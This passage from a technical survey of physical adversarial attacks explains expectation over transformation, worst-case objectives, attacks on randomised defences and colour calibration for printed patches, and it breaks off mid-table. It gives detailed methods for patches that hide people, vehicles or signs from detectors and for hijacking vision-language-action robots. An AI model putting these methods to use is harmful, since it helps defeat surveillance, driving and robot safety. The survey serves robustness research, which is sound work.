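The outer update then changes the mesh to lower the average loss over that set. Miao and colleagues compared the method with EOT under rotation, on test objects that the classifiers recognised before they were perturbed. They also ran a version that started each search at random.

| Classifier | EOT | MaxOT, random starts | MaxOT |
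|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 76.20% | 80.59% | 82.50% |
| PointNet++ | 74.28% | 81.09% | 84.14% |
| DGCNN | 65.72% | 70.25% | 72.40% |

More than two thirds of the gain remained with random starts, so most of it came from the uphill search rather than the statistical model. EOT and MaxOT distorted the objects by almost the same amount, so a larger perturbation does not explain the gain. The team also 3D-printed and scanned 50 objects made with each method, and the success rate against PointNet was 80.12% for MaxOT and 72.36% for EOT. A 3D scanner records shape, so this test did not involve printed colours, lighting or a camera's processing. MaxOT also needed fewer iterations than EOT, but each of its iterations includes an inner search, so computation fell by less than the number of iterations did.

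### Between the average and the worst case

Wang and colleagues give each of $K$ kinds of transformation a weight $w_i$ and let the weights adapt. With $p_i$ for the distribution of the $i$-th kind and $f$ for the attacker's loss, they solve

$$\min_{\delta} \; \max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim p_i}\big[f(t(x+\delta))\big] - \frac{\gamma}{2} \Big\lVert w - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{K} \Big\rVert_2^2$$

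where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The last term penalises unequal weights. With a very large $\gamma$ the weights stay equal, which gives EOT's plain average. With $\gamma$ near zero all the weight goes to the hardest kind, which they say makes the optimisation unstable. The algorithm alternates one step on the perturbation with one step on the weights.

On four classifiers, the share of pictures that fooled the model in all six versions was 4 to 7 percentage points higher with adaptive weights than with equal weights. The gain came from the hard versions, while the attack became slightly weaker on the easy ones. For example, one classifier's accuracy fell from 21.9% to 14.8% on horizontally flipped pictures and rose from 7.7% to 8.5% on unflipped ones.

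Average success also rose by about one point. This was possible because the equal-weights attack had not found the perturbation with the highest average success. Such attacks optimise a smooth substitute for success and stop after a limited number of steps (20 in this experiment). Some of the advantage of worst-case methods may therefore come from better optimisation rather than the different goal.

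*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to vehicle camouflage, sampling a view or lighting condition more often if the attack has been failing there. Its loss is the detector's confidence, without a logarithm, so minimizing a plain average would do little to improve the attack on views where that confidence is close to 1.

### When the worst case wastes the budget

Preparing for the hardest condition uses perturbation budget that would otherwise strengthen the attack in common ones. In the four-pixel model from the previous section, the weights were (3, −1, 3, −1), each pixel could change by up to 0.2, and the model's answer changed once the score rose by 1. If the image is shifted by one pixel in only 1% of views, the averaged gradient is (2.96, −0.96, 2.96, −0.96), so EOT produces the alternating pattern, which adds 1.6 to the score and succeeds in 99% of views.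 A worst-case attacker must use the uniform pattern, which adds 0.8 in every view and never succeeds.

If the shift occurs only in the attacker's simulation, the attacker gains nothing from this sacrifice. A maximum, unlike an average, does not give rare conditions less weight, so one unrealistic transformation in $T$ can determine the whole result. The problem is worse if $T$ includes views from behind the object, where the patch is out of sight, because then no change to the patch improves the worst case and its gradient is zero. A set-share goal avoids this problem as long as such views make up less than the share that the attacker is willing to lose.

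### The proxy argument

All four goals depend on $T$, which the attacker has to invent. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can capture the true distribution without perfectly modelling all the physics involved. Their case for using EOT anyway has three premises:

1. The true distribution of physical transformations is unknown.
2. An attacker can find a perturbation that succeeds over a crude substitute, or proxy.
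3. If the proxy covers the true distribution, success on the proxy carries over to the physical world.

The true distribution is unknown partly because it varies with the place, the camera and the route past the object. A camera on a car, for example, sees roadside signs mostly from one side. Athalye and colleagues photographed their printed objects by walking around them, and they note that these viewpoints were not a random sample from any defined distribution. The 59% adversariality of their baseball therefore describes only the views they photographed.

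The team's high average success rates in software are good evidence that attacks can succeed over a simulated distribution that only roughly matches physical conditions. For the printed objects, the team widened the range of simulated colour errors instead of measuring the printer's. Brightness could shift by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 in the flat-image test, and could also be as much as halved or doubled. Each colour channel had its own random error. This rough approach probably made the perturbation more visible, since the team expected that a more detailed model of the printer's colours would have allowed a fainter one.

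The weakest premise is the one about coverage. For a perturbation that succeeds under every transformation in the proxy, coverage is enough, because it also succeeds on any subset. A high average gives a weaker guarantee. If no condition is more than $c$ times as common in reality as in the proxy, then

$$\Pr_{\text{real}}[\text{failure}] \le c \, \Pr_{\text{proxy}}[\text{failure}]$$

The flat images failed under 3.6% of the sampled transformations on average. If a camera produced only a tenth of those transformations, all equally often, $c$ would be 10 and the failure rate could be as high as 36%, since all the failures might fall within that tenth.

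However, a proxy may not need to include every real effect. Xu and Singh optimised universal perturbations on random combinations of simple spectral, spatial and colour transformations, and report that the perturbations also survive a variety of unseen transformations. They took these three families from research on data augmentation, where training on such combinations had helped models cope with frost, motion blur and JPEG compression. Their tests were digital, so the result supports generalisation only from one set of simulated effects to another.

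### Fixed patches in changing scenes

Yuan and Zhang tested the coverage premise more directly, by optimising a patch from a single view and then changing the scene around it. Their system, AdvScene, reconstructs a real scene from photographs as a cloud of small coloured blobs called 3D Gaussians, attaches the patch to a surface in it, and renders the result from new positions. They measure the patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions $\theta$ in which the attack succeeds:

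$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid \mathcal{S}(\theta) = 1\}$$

$\Theta$ is the set of conditions tested, and $\mathcal{S}(\theta)$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The AdvScene paper validates its system against photographs of printed patches and compares it with a simpler method that warps the flat patch and pastes it into the image, much as expectation over transformation usually does. For views from within a metre and more than 45 degrees off centre, where the printed patches almost never worked, pasting predicted a success rate of 59.85% and AdvScene predicted zero. A pasted patch can keep a front-facing appearance that a real one loses when seen from the side, so a perturbation can succeed in pasted images and still fail in the physical scene.

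From one to three metres away, the patches succeeded in 66.89% of views at angles beyond 45 degrees, slightly more than in views from nearly straight on. Both rates combine results from several objects, so a different mix of objects may explain part of the difference.

AdvScene's overall prediction of 45.96% was very close to the measured 45.26%, but this average also hides errors. For nearly frontal views from three metres or more, it predicted 42.17%, but the measured rate was 24.70%. Yuan and Zhang therefore based their main conclusions on closer views.

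They then rendered 2,457 views of each of 59 scenes of everyday objects. Targeted attacks succeeded most often near the view used for optimisation and became much weaker as the camera moved around the object or away from it. Rolling the camera mattered less, since it barely changes the patch's visible shape. In 28 driving scenes, where the patches were meant to hide traffic signs from detectors, the envelopes were lopsided because the car passed each sign on one side.

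Using targeted attacks on the everyday objects, they also compared four strengths of EOT:

| EOT setting | Draws per step | Rotation, up to | Scale | Brightness multiplier | Success away from the original view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | Almost none |
| Weak | 4 | 5° | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.05 | Slightly better |
| Strong | 8 | 20° | 0.7 to 1.25 | 0.75 to 1.25 | Much better |
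| Very strong | 16 | 30° | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.65 to 1.35 | About the same as strong |

The transformation ranges had to be wide enough to make a difference, but widening them further did not consistently improve results. The number of draws also changed between settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of range.

Patches optimised only for geometric changes (cropping, perspective, rotation, shifting and scaling) worked nearly as well across viewing angles as patches optimised for the full set of transformations, although the full-set patches worked over a wider range of distances. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and compression, or only for lower camera resolution and coarser colour values, almost never worked from new viewpoints.

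## Estimating the expectation, and attacks on defences that randomise their input

Even with a well-chosen transformation distribution, EOT only estimates the average gradient, from $n$ random draws per step. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for the $i$-th draw, $G$ the true average gradient, and $\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert g_i - G \rVert_2^2$ the variance of a single draw. If the draws are independent, the estimate is unbiased and its expected squared error is

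$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i - G \Big\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many draws.

The four-pixel model with weights (3, −1, 3, −1), which receives a shifted image half the time, shows how this error affects an attack. Many attacks use only the signs of the estimate, and the true average gradient, (1, 1, 1, 1), has four positive signs. One draw never gives all four, but averaging eight draws does so 71% of the time, 16 draws 92% and 32 draws 99%. Taking more steps with one draw each does not help, because the signed updates cancel on average.

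### More draws or more steps

An attack with $T$ steps and $n$ draws per step computes $nT$ gradients. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compares attacks by this product, since an attacker can use the same computation for a few accurate steps or many noisy ones.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a standard result for smooth, convex problems: with a suitable step size, the error after $T$ steps is of order $1/T + \sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Averaging $n$ draws replaces $\sigma$ with $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For a total of $B = nT$ gradients, the error is then of order

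$$\frac{n}{B} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{B}}$$

Only the first term depends on $n$, and it is smallest with one draw per step, because noise averages out across steps as well as within them. But neural networks are not convex, and the result does not cover signed steps. Several draws per step can also save time, since a graphics processor with enough memory can handle them in parallel, while steps must run one after another.

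Two physical-patch papers from 2026 use eight draws per update. Yuan and Zhang allow up to 5,000 updates from each of three random starts, or up to 40,000 draws per start. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* makes 14,000 updates, or 112,000 draws. Both use Adam, an optimiser that follows a running average of past gradients. At their settings the average spans roughly the last ten steps, so each update reflects many more than eight draws. Some attacks on 3D objects reuse rendered views from one step to the next, which makes successive errors similar, so averaging reduces them less.

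The most direct measurements of estimation error come from research on defences that randomise their input.

### Randomised defences

A defence that randomises its input applies a random transformation $t$ to each input $x$ and gives $t(x)$ to the classifier. The randomness is now part of the target model, and the defender chooses the distribution of $t$.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues argued that researchers had been evaluating defences that randomise their input wrongly. An attack that computes its gradient from a single random transformation estimates the randomised model's gradient poorly. The attack may then fail, making the defence look robust only because the attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues instead used EOT, which averages the gradient over many transformations. They assumed that the attacker knows the distribution of transformations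 but cannot predict which one the defence will apply at test time.

One of the defences resized each image to a random size between 200 and 330 pixels and padded it with zeros. With 30 draws per step and a budget of 8 grey levels, EOT reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Seven of the nine defences in the study relied on misleading or unusable gradients. The team's attacks, which included other techniques for defences without random transformations, broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

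### When one draw is enough

Gao and colleagues later tested whether those attacks had needed EOT by repeating five published evaluations with a single draw per step. They otherwise changed only settings such as the number of steps and the step size.

| Defence | EOT attack, steps × draws | Success | One-draw attack, steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
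| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random removal of activations inside the network | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation function | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detection of attacks by adding noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The discontinuous function is deterministic. The original attack averaged over random noise to obtain a usable gradient, as the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* explains.

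Gao and colleagues also tested a defence that rotates images by up to 90 degrees in either direction. For both targeted and untargeted attacks, fifty steps with one draw each worked as well as ten steps with five draws each. They concluded that most of these defences were not random enough to defeat an ordinary iterative attack, which uses a new draw at every step and so implicitly averages over the draws. Similarly, in the four-pixel model with weights (3, 1, 3, 1), a signed attack gains nothing from a second draw because both possible draws give four positive signs.

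EOT did help against stronger randomness. When the defence added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a colour scale from 0 to 1, a targeted attack with 100 steps and ten draws succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an attack that used the same amount of computation on 1,000 steps with one draw. The convex result would not predict this advantage, which may arise because the attacks took signed steps of constant size.

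Defenders can add only so much randomness, because the classifier still has to recognise the transformed images. Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that decides whether a single number came from a group centred on −1 or one centred on +1. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move the number by 1. The defence adds a random value with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

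| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Random value added | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Decision threshold adjusted to the added value | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% |

Each measure that restores accuracy also removes some of the protection. In experiments, fine-tuning image classifiers on transformed pictures raised accuracy but weakened the defence.

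### Averaging losses or averaging outputs

Sitawarin and colleagues studied a defence with much more randomness, based on the earlier Barrage of Random Transforms. Their defence draws on 33 kinds of transformation, including noise, blur, colour changes and swirls, and applies them in random order and at random strengths. It classifies 20 transformed copies of each image and averages the predicted probabilities. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it labelled 89.0% of clean images correctly. Under a standard EOT attack with a budget of 16, its robust accuracy, the share of images it still labelled correctly, was 70.8%.

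This attack averages the loss over draws. With $L$ for the loss, $f$ for the classifier's output and $y$ for the true class, an untargeted attack maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(t_i(x')), y\big)$$

The defence, however, averages outputs before it decides, so an attack that matches it would maximise

$$L\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t_i(x')), \, y\Big)$$

When a defence averages its predicted probabilities over random draws, the perturbation with the higher average loss isn't always the one that fools it. Suppose there are two classes and two draws. One perturbation lowers the true class's probability to 0.02 on the first draw but leaves it at 0.99 on the second, while another gives 0.45 on both. The first has the higher average loss, 1.96 against 0.80, but the true class's average probability is 0.505, so the defence still answers correctly. The second fools the defence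 because it brings that average down to 0.45.

Averaging outputs also changes the noise. When the attack averages losses, each draw's gradient has its own weight, which depends on how well the classifier did on that draw. Under output averaging, all the draws share the same weights. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the spread of the gradients in three ways:

- the variance per pixel
- the cosine similarity between each draw's gradient and the mean, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles
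- the share of pixels for which the two have the same sign

In the original four-pixel example, each draw has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the true average, and half of its signs match the average's. In the study, attacks with lower spread tended to be more successful. The table shows robust accuracy after 200 steps, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The last row averages the classifier's raw scores and uses a linear loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score.

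| What the attack averages | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Probabilities | 73.8% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
| Raw scores, linear loss | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |

Extra draws helped only the attacks that averaged outputs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the loss-averaging attack used a different random order of transformations for every draw, while the others used one order for all the draws in a step. In a separate test of loss averaging, using one order per step reduced robust accuracy from 70.8% to 51.4%. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the improvement in the attack to lower variance and accept that each step's gradient is biased towards one order. But the measured variance fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, which seems a small change for such a large effect. The attack still covered many orders over time, because it chose a new one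 at every step.

Their strongest attack reduced robust accuracy to 6.3%. It combined the linear loss with a method that reduces some layers' influence on the gradient and an optimiser that keeps several running averages of past gradients. Robust accuracy was 51% without the running averages, and 23% with them but without the linear loss. The attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results levelled off. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where standard EOT reduced robust accuracy to 33.8% and the new attack reduced it to 29.9%.

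### Robust accuracy at 5, 10 and 20 draws

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) designed a defence to make estimation harder. It passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, and trains the filters so that the classifier's gradients through them point in different directions. They attacked a vision transformer protected this way, varying only the number of draws per step and the budget, given here in grey levels.

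| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At a budget of 4, going from 5 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by 19 percentage points to 38.57%, and accuracy was still falling at 20 draws. The paper's main results for this model and budget are 56.74% under EOT and 64.17% under a five-draw attack that combines EOT with an approximate gradient for the filters. Both are well above the 20-draw result, so they overstate the defence's robustness.

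Random sampling is also unnecessary with only four filters. An attacker could run each filter once per step and get the exact average from four gradients, whereas five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time.

### EOT as a transfer attack

Diffusion-based defences have far more possible draws. They add fresh random noise to each image and use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove it before classification, so the cleaned image differs each time. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, compared EOT with an attack given the exact random numbers the defence will use. The two attacks' perturbations had an average correlation of only 0.17. Perturbations computed for two different sets of random numbers had a correlation of 0.08.

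They therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack, because it optimises against the average of many versions of the defence and the perturbation must then work on a version the attacker has not seen. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, robust accuracy was 71.9% under an ordinary attack, 59.3% under EOT and 23.7% when the attacker knew the random numbers. They conclude that most of the apparent robustness comes from the difficulty of finding a good attack direction, which EOT only partly removes.

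A low correlation does not by itself mean that EOT has estimated the average badly. Suppose the gradients for different draws have equal length and any two have a cosine similarity of $\rho$. The average of $n$ of them then has a similarity to the gradient for a new draw of

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}}$$

With $\rho = 0.08$, this rises to only 0.28 as $n$ grows without limit. The formula is a rough guide here, since Liu and Wei compared finished perturbations rather than single gradients. It suggests that more draws could improve on 0.17 but still leave the attack far from the best direction for any one draw. Liu and Wei also expect EOT with many more draws to lower the measured robustness.

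### Physical objects and tests of defences

This limit is unavoidable for a physical object, because a single printed pattern has to work in many camera frames, each with its own viewpoint, light and noise. The average over draws is the right target even if it correlates weakly with the best perturbation for each frame, as it will when gradients from different views conflict. Averaging outputs is also less suitable here, because a system that classifies each frame separately does not average its scores. A very strong result in one frame therefore cannot make up for a failure in the next.

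A weak attack makes the estimate of a defence's robustness too high, so testers should increase the number of draws and steps until robust accuracy stops falling. Too few draws at the prediction stage can make the estimate too low, because the defence may misclassify an image once by chance. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that testers should judge a randomised defence by its average prediction. Attacks typically used 10 to 30 draws, but the defence in that paper needed about 150 for a stable answer.

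Sitawarin and colleagues found a similar problem with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that usually stops at the first misclassification. Their defence's robust accuracy was 77.3% if a single error counted as a successful attack, but 85.5% when they classified the resulting images again with new random draws.

Liu and Wei's test with known random numbers shows how much of the defence's protection depends on the attacker not knowing them, and how much remains when the attacker does. Which figure matters depends on whether an attacker could learn or control the random numbers the defence uses.

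## Printable colours and the mapping from printer to camera

Averaging over random transformations suits effects that differ from one photograph to the next, but printing also changes colours in nearly the same way every time. Some colours cannot be printed, and many others come out slightly wrong. These errors are large compared with an ordinary perturbation. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues fooled face-recognition classifiers by changing the pixels of a face in a digital image by an average of 1.7 grey levels. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error per pixel was 22.9.

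### Out-of-gamut colours and colour shift

Measurements give an exact definition of the gamut, the set of colours that a printer can reproduce. Let $m(c)$ be the colour that a camera or scanner records where the file contains the colour $c$, with red, green and blue values between 0 and 1. The measured gamut contains every colour that some file value produces:

$$G = \{\, m(c) : c \in [0,1]^3 \,\}$$

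An out-of-gamut colour lies outside $G$. No file value produces it, so the attacker has to design a pattern without it. A colour shift occurs when a colour $c$ lies inside $G$ but $m(c) \neq c$. The attacker can correct a shift by sending the printer a different value.

Consider a printer that produces only greys. Black ink still reflects some light and the paper is not perfectly white, so suppose $m(c) = 0.1 + 0.7c$. The gamut then runs from 0.1 to 0.8. A file value of 0.5 comes out as 0.45, so an attacker who wants 0.5 can send 0.57 instead. The closest the printer can get to a grey of 0.95 is 0.8.

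Printer software usually moves out-of-gamut colours onto the gamut's boundary, so two different bright reds in the file may print as the same red, and any part of the pattern that relied on the contrast between them disappears. As Shrestha and colleagues point out, the available palette depends on both the printer and the material, so a chart printed on glossy paper is a poor guide to how colours will print on vinyl. If the attacker measures the colours with a camera, $m$ also depends on the lighting and the camera's processing.

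### The non-printability score

Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score to steer an attack away from colours that a printer cannot produce. For a pixel $\hat{p}$ and a set $P$ of printable colours, it multiplies the distances from the pixel to every colour in the set:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

A pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. A pixel that matches any printable colour scores zero, because one of the factors in its score is zero. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sharif and colleagues printed a palette containing a fifth of the RGB colour space, photographed it, and treated the colours in the photograph as printable. This gave them at least 10,000 colours, so they kept 30 representative ones to save computation.

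Later papers often credit this work but use a different formula. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a printed patch that hides people from a detector. They add up each pixel's distance to the nearest colour in a printable set $C$:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{\hat{p}} \min_{c \in C} |\hat{p} - c|$$

Wei and colleagues give a version of the score that squares the distance. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, average over the pixels instead of summing, so the score does not grow with the size of the patch.

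To see how the formulas differ, suppose the list holds only three printable colours: a near-black (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), a paper white (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and a muted red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2).

| Pixel | Distance to black | Distance to white | Distance to muted red | Product | Nearest | Nearest, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muted red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure red (1, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
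| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Pure red scores about twice as high as mid-grey under the original formula, but under the nearest-colour formula mid-grey is slightly less printable than red. The product also depends heavily on the number of colours in the list. A pixel at a distance of 0.5 from each of 30 colours would score $0.5^{30}$, or about one billionth, so the penalty would need an enormous weight to have any effect.

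Mid-grey should have no penalty, because a printer that can produce black and white can also produce the greys between them by leaving gaps between its dots of ink. The formulas penalise mid-grey because the list contains isolated points, whereas the gamut is a continuous volume. A longer list reduces this error for the nearest-colour formula.

### Weaknesses of the score

The score's usefulness depends on how accurately its list represents the colours the printer can produce. Shrestha and colleagues object that researchers typically compute the score against a generic set of colours instead of measuring the printer they use. This objection fits later studies that reuse a ready-made list. Shrestha and colleagues also direct it at the 2016 paper, but Sharif and colleagues did print and photograph their own palette.

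Distance in RGB is also a poor measure of how different two colours look. In the sRGB encoding, raising the green value of a mid-grey by 0.2 increases its CIELAB lightness by about 15 units, while raising its blue value by 0.2 adds only about 2. However, a distance based on human vision may give little weight to a difference that people barely see but that strongly affects the target model, which receives RGB values.

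The score also doesn't account for colour shift. In the grey example, the list of printable colours includes 0.8, because blank paper produces it. A pixel with a file value of 0.8 therefore scores zero but prints as 0.66. The score tests whether the printer can produce a colour, but the attacker also needs to know which file value will produce it.

### Penalties and hard limits

The simplest remedy adds the score to the attack's loss:

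1. The attacker chooses a list of printable colours.
2. At each step of the optimisation, a program computes the score of the current pattern.
3. It multiplies the score by a weight, adds it to the loss, and updates the pattern to reduce the total.

Thys and colleagues minimise $\alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$, where $L_{nps}$ is the colour penalty, $L_{tv}$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and $L_{obj}$ is the detector's highest confidence that the image contains an object. They set the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trial and error. They judged the printed patch from video footage and did not report a success rate. They also did not test a patch optimised without the colour penalty, so their results do not show how much it helped.

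Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, abandoned the penalty because they found its weight hard to choose and because it is not smooth, which makes the optimisation difficult. With the nearest-colour formula, for example, the gradient jumps whenever a different printable colour becomes the nearest.

Shrestha and colleagues smooth out these jumps with a soft minimum. With $\Delta E(\hat{p}, c_k)$ for the perceived difference between a pixel and the $k$-th allowed colour, they penalise

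$$-\beta \log \sum_{k} \exp\!\big(-\Delta E(\hat{p}, c_k)/\beta\big)$$

with $\beta = 0.25$. If the three nearest colours lie at distances of 3.0, 3.2 and 5.0, they contribute 69%, 31% and almost none of the gradient. The penalty can therefore pull a pixel towards either of two close candidates.

A penalty only discourages unprintable colours, and a strong enough attack gradient can outweigh it. Shrestha and colleagues therefore also impose a hard limit, replacing every colour in the pattern with an allowed one before pasting the patch into an image. This replacement has no useful gradient, so their optimiser computes gradients as if the replacement had changed nothing. They also tried storing a score for each allowed colour in each region of the pattern and adjusting those scores directly. When they fitted patches to four fixed images, this reduced the loss to 0.43, compared with 0.68 for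 the original method, but the success rates on held-out images were almost the same, at 13.9% and 13.6%.

### Maps fitted to a colour chart

An attacker can print a colour chart, photograph or scan it, and pair each colour value in the file with the value recorded. The attacker can then use these pairs to estimate $m$ itself, and so deal with colour shift.

Sharif and colleagues applied such a map after the optimisation:

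1. They recorded how a range of file colours came out in print.
2. They optimised the pattern with the non-printability penalty, without simulating colour shift.
3. They replaced each colour $p$ in the finished pattern with the value $\tilde{p}$ that minimised $|p - m(\tilde{p})|$, and printed the result.

The penalty discouraged colours outside the printer's gamut, and the map corrected the colour shift. In the grey example, the last step changes 0.5 to 0.57. But if the penalty fails to remove a grey of 0.95, the best available file value is 1, which prints as 0.8. The optimisation did not account for this error of 0.15, so the rest of the pattern does not compensate for it.

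Xu and colleagues put the map inside the optimisation instead:

1. They printed a colour chart on a T-shirt and matched 960 of its cells to the original digital colours.
2. They fitted a quadratic polynomial that predicts the printed colour from the digital one, minimising the mean squared error.
3. At each optimisation step, they warped the pattern like moving cloth, passed its colours through the polynomial, and pasted it into a video frame.
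4. They computed the gradient back through the polynomial to the colours in the file.

A full quadratic in three colour values has ten coefficients for each output channel, or 30 in all, so 960 cells are plenty to fit it. During optimisation the detector receives only predicted print colours, so no separate penalty is needed. If a pixel would work best at 0.95 but can reach only 0.8, the optimiser can adjust other pixels to compensate. The approach still depends on how well the quadratic fits. Near the edge of a gamut, printed colours stop changing even as the file values rise. A quadratic cannot fit such a sharp bend and may predict colours that the printer cannot produce.

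The T-shirt hid its wearer from the detector YOLOv2 in 57% of the physical test frames, compared with 18% for a T-shirt carrying the patch design of Thys and colleagues. Much of this gain came from modelling the cloth, since the success rate was 37% without it. Xu and colleagues did not test a version that left out only the colour map, so the map's contribution is unknown.

*TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to map digital colours to photographed ones. The attack targets vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and specifically those that produce an intermediate plan before they act. Huang and colleagues printed a colour board, photographed it under real-world conditions, and trained the network to predict the photographed colours from the digital ones. The network takes three colour values, passes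 them through two layers of 16 units each, and returns three colour values. During the attack, the patch goes through this network before a perspective transformation places it on the simulated table.

The network has 387 parameters, so it can fit sharper curves than a quadratic can, but it needs a chart with enough colours to avoid overfitting. In 15 trials with a printed patch, the attack altered at least one step of the robot's reasoning 13 times, and the robot carried out the attacker's whole task five times. Huang and colleagues report no success rate without colour calibration, so the only evidence for the calibration itself is side-by-side pictures in which the simulated patch looks more like the real one with calibration than without it.

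All three maps treat each pixel separately, so they cannot represent ink spreading between neighbouring dots. A map made from photographs is accurate only under similar lighting and with a similar camera. A scanner uses its own constant light, which isolates the printer's errors but leaves out the effects of the scene.

### Random colour errors

A colour chart describes only the print it came from. Athalye and colleagues used random colour errors under EOT instead, because colour accuracy varied from one of their 3D prints to the next. In a simple version, each draw replaces the values $x_k$ in each colour channel $k$ with $a_k x_k + b_k$, where the multiplier $a_k$ and offset $b_k$ are random.

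This method requires no chart, but the attacker has to guess the ranges. Suppose the multiplier varies from 0.9 to 1.1 and the offset from −0.05 to 0.05. In the grey example, a mid-grey file value of 0.5 prints as 0.45, within the simulated range of 0.40 to 0.60. The brightest file value, 1, prints as 0.8, below the simulated minimum of 0.85. Wider ranges would cover both values but, as usual, would require a stronger perturbation.

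### Choosing between them

The choice depends mainly on how much of the colour error is the same in every print. Let $b$ be the average shift of a colour and $s$ the standard deviation from print to print. The typical error is then

$$\sqrt{b^2 + s^2}$$

and a perfect map removes $b$ but not $s$. If $b$ is 0.08 and $s$ is 0.02, the map reduces the error from 0.082 to 0.02. If the two values are the other way round, the error falls only from 0.082 to 0.08, and measuring a chart is hardly worth the trouble.

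A fitted map is therefore better when the attacker will use the same printer, material, lighting and camera that were used for the chart. Random colour errors are better when prints vary or the attacker does not know which printer or camera will be used. A penalty suits an attacker who has a rough list of printable colours but no paired measurements, and it protects only against out-of-gamut colours.

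Some attacks combine these methods. Xu and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, use a map for the predictable shift and random transformations for the rest. The transformations then need to cover only the remaining error, so their ranges can be narrower and the perturbation fainter. Na and colleagues combine a printability penalty with random contrast, brightness and noise.

### A measured gamut against a colour cube

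Restricting the colours gives the attacker fewer options, which might weaken an attack. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with their vehicle roof decals. They printed a chart of 216 colours on their own printer and material, scanned it, and used markers in its corners to straighten the scan before comparing each printed colour with the one in the file.

Colour difference, written $\Delta E$, is given here in CIEDE2000, a refined version of distance in CIELAB. A difference of 1 is roughly the smallest that people notice. The median difference was 14.4, and one colour in twenty was off by more than 24.9. Average chroma, the distance of a colour from grey in CIELAB, fell from 60.1 to 32.7, so the printed colours were about 46% less saturated. These figures combine the effects of the limited gamut and of colour shift, because the chart records only how each colour came out.

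The researchers then optimised two patches that shared all 17 recorded settings, including the number of steps, the patch size and the training images. The patches differed only in the ink set, the list of colours the optimiser could use. One used an evenly spaced cube of RGB colours and the other used colours measured from the chart. The median difference between a patch's colours and the nearest reproducible colour was 8.0 for the cube and 0.0 for the measured set.

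They ran each optimisation with three random seeds and tested the patches on 2,534 simulated views. The 13 test conditions were six segmentation models with fixed classes, four detectors, and three prompts for CLIPSeg, an open-vocabulary segmentation model that takes the class name as text. One prompt, "a vehicle seen from above", produced no result because CLIPSeg did not locate any vehicle well enough in the clean images. The table shows success rates averaged over the three seeds. The control is again the unoptimised decal, and the differences were calculated from unrounded rates.

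| Model | Control | Colour cube | Measured gamut | Difference, points | Do the seed ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% | +12.0 | No |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% | +4.1 | No |
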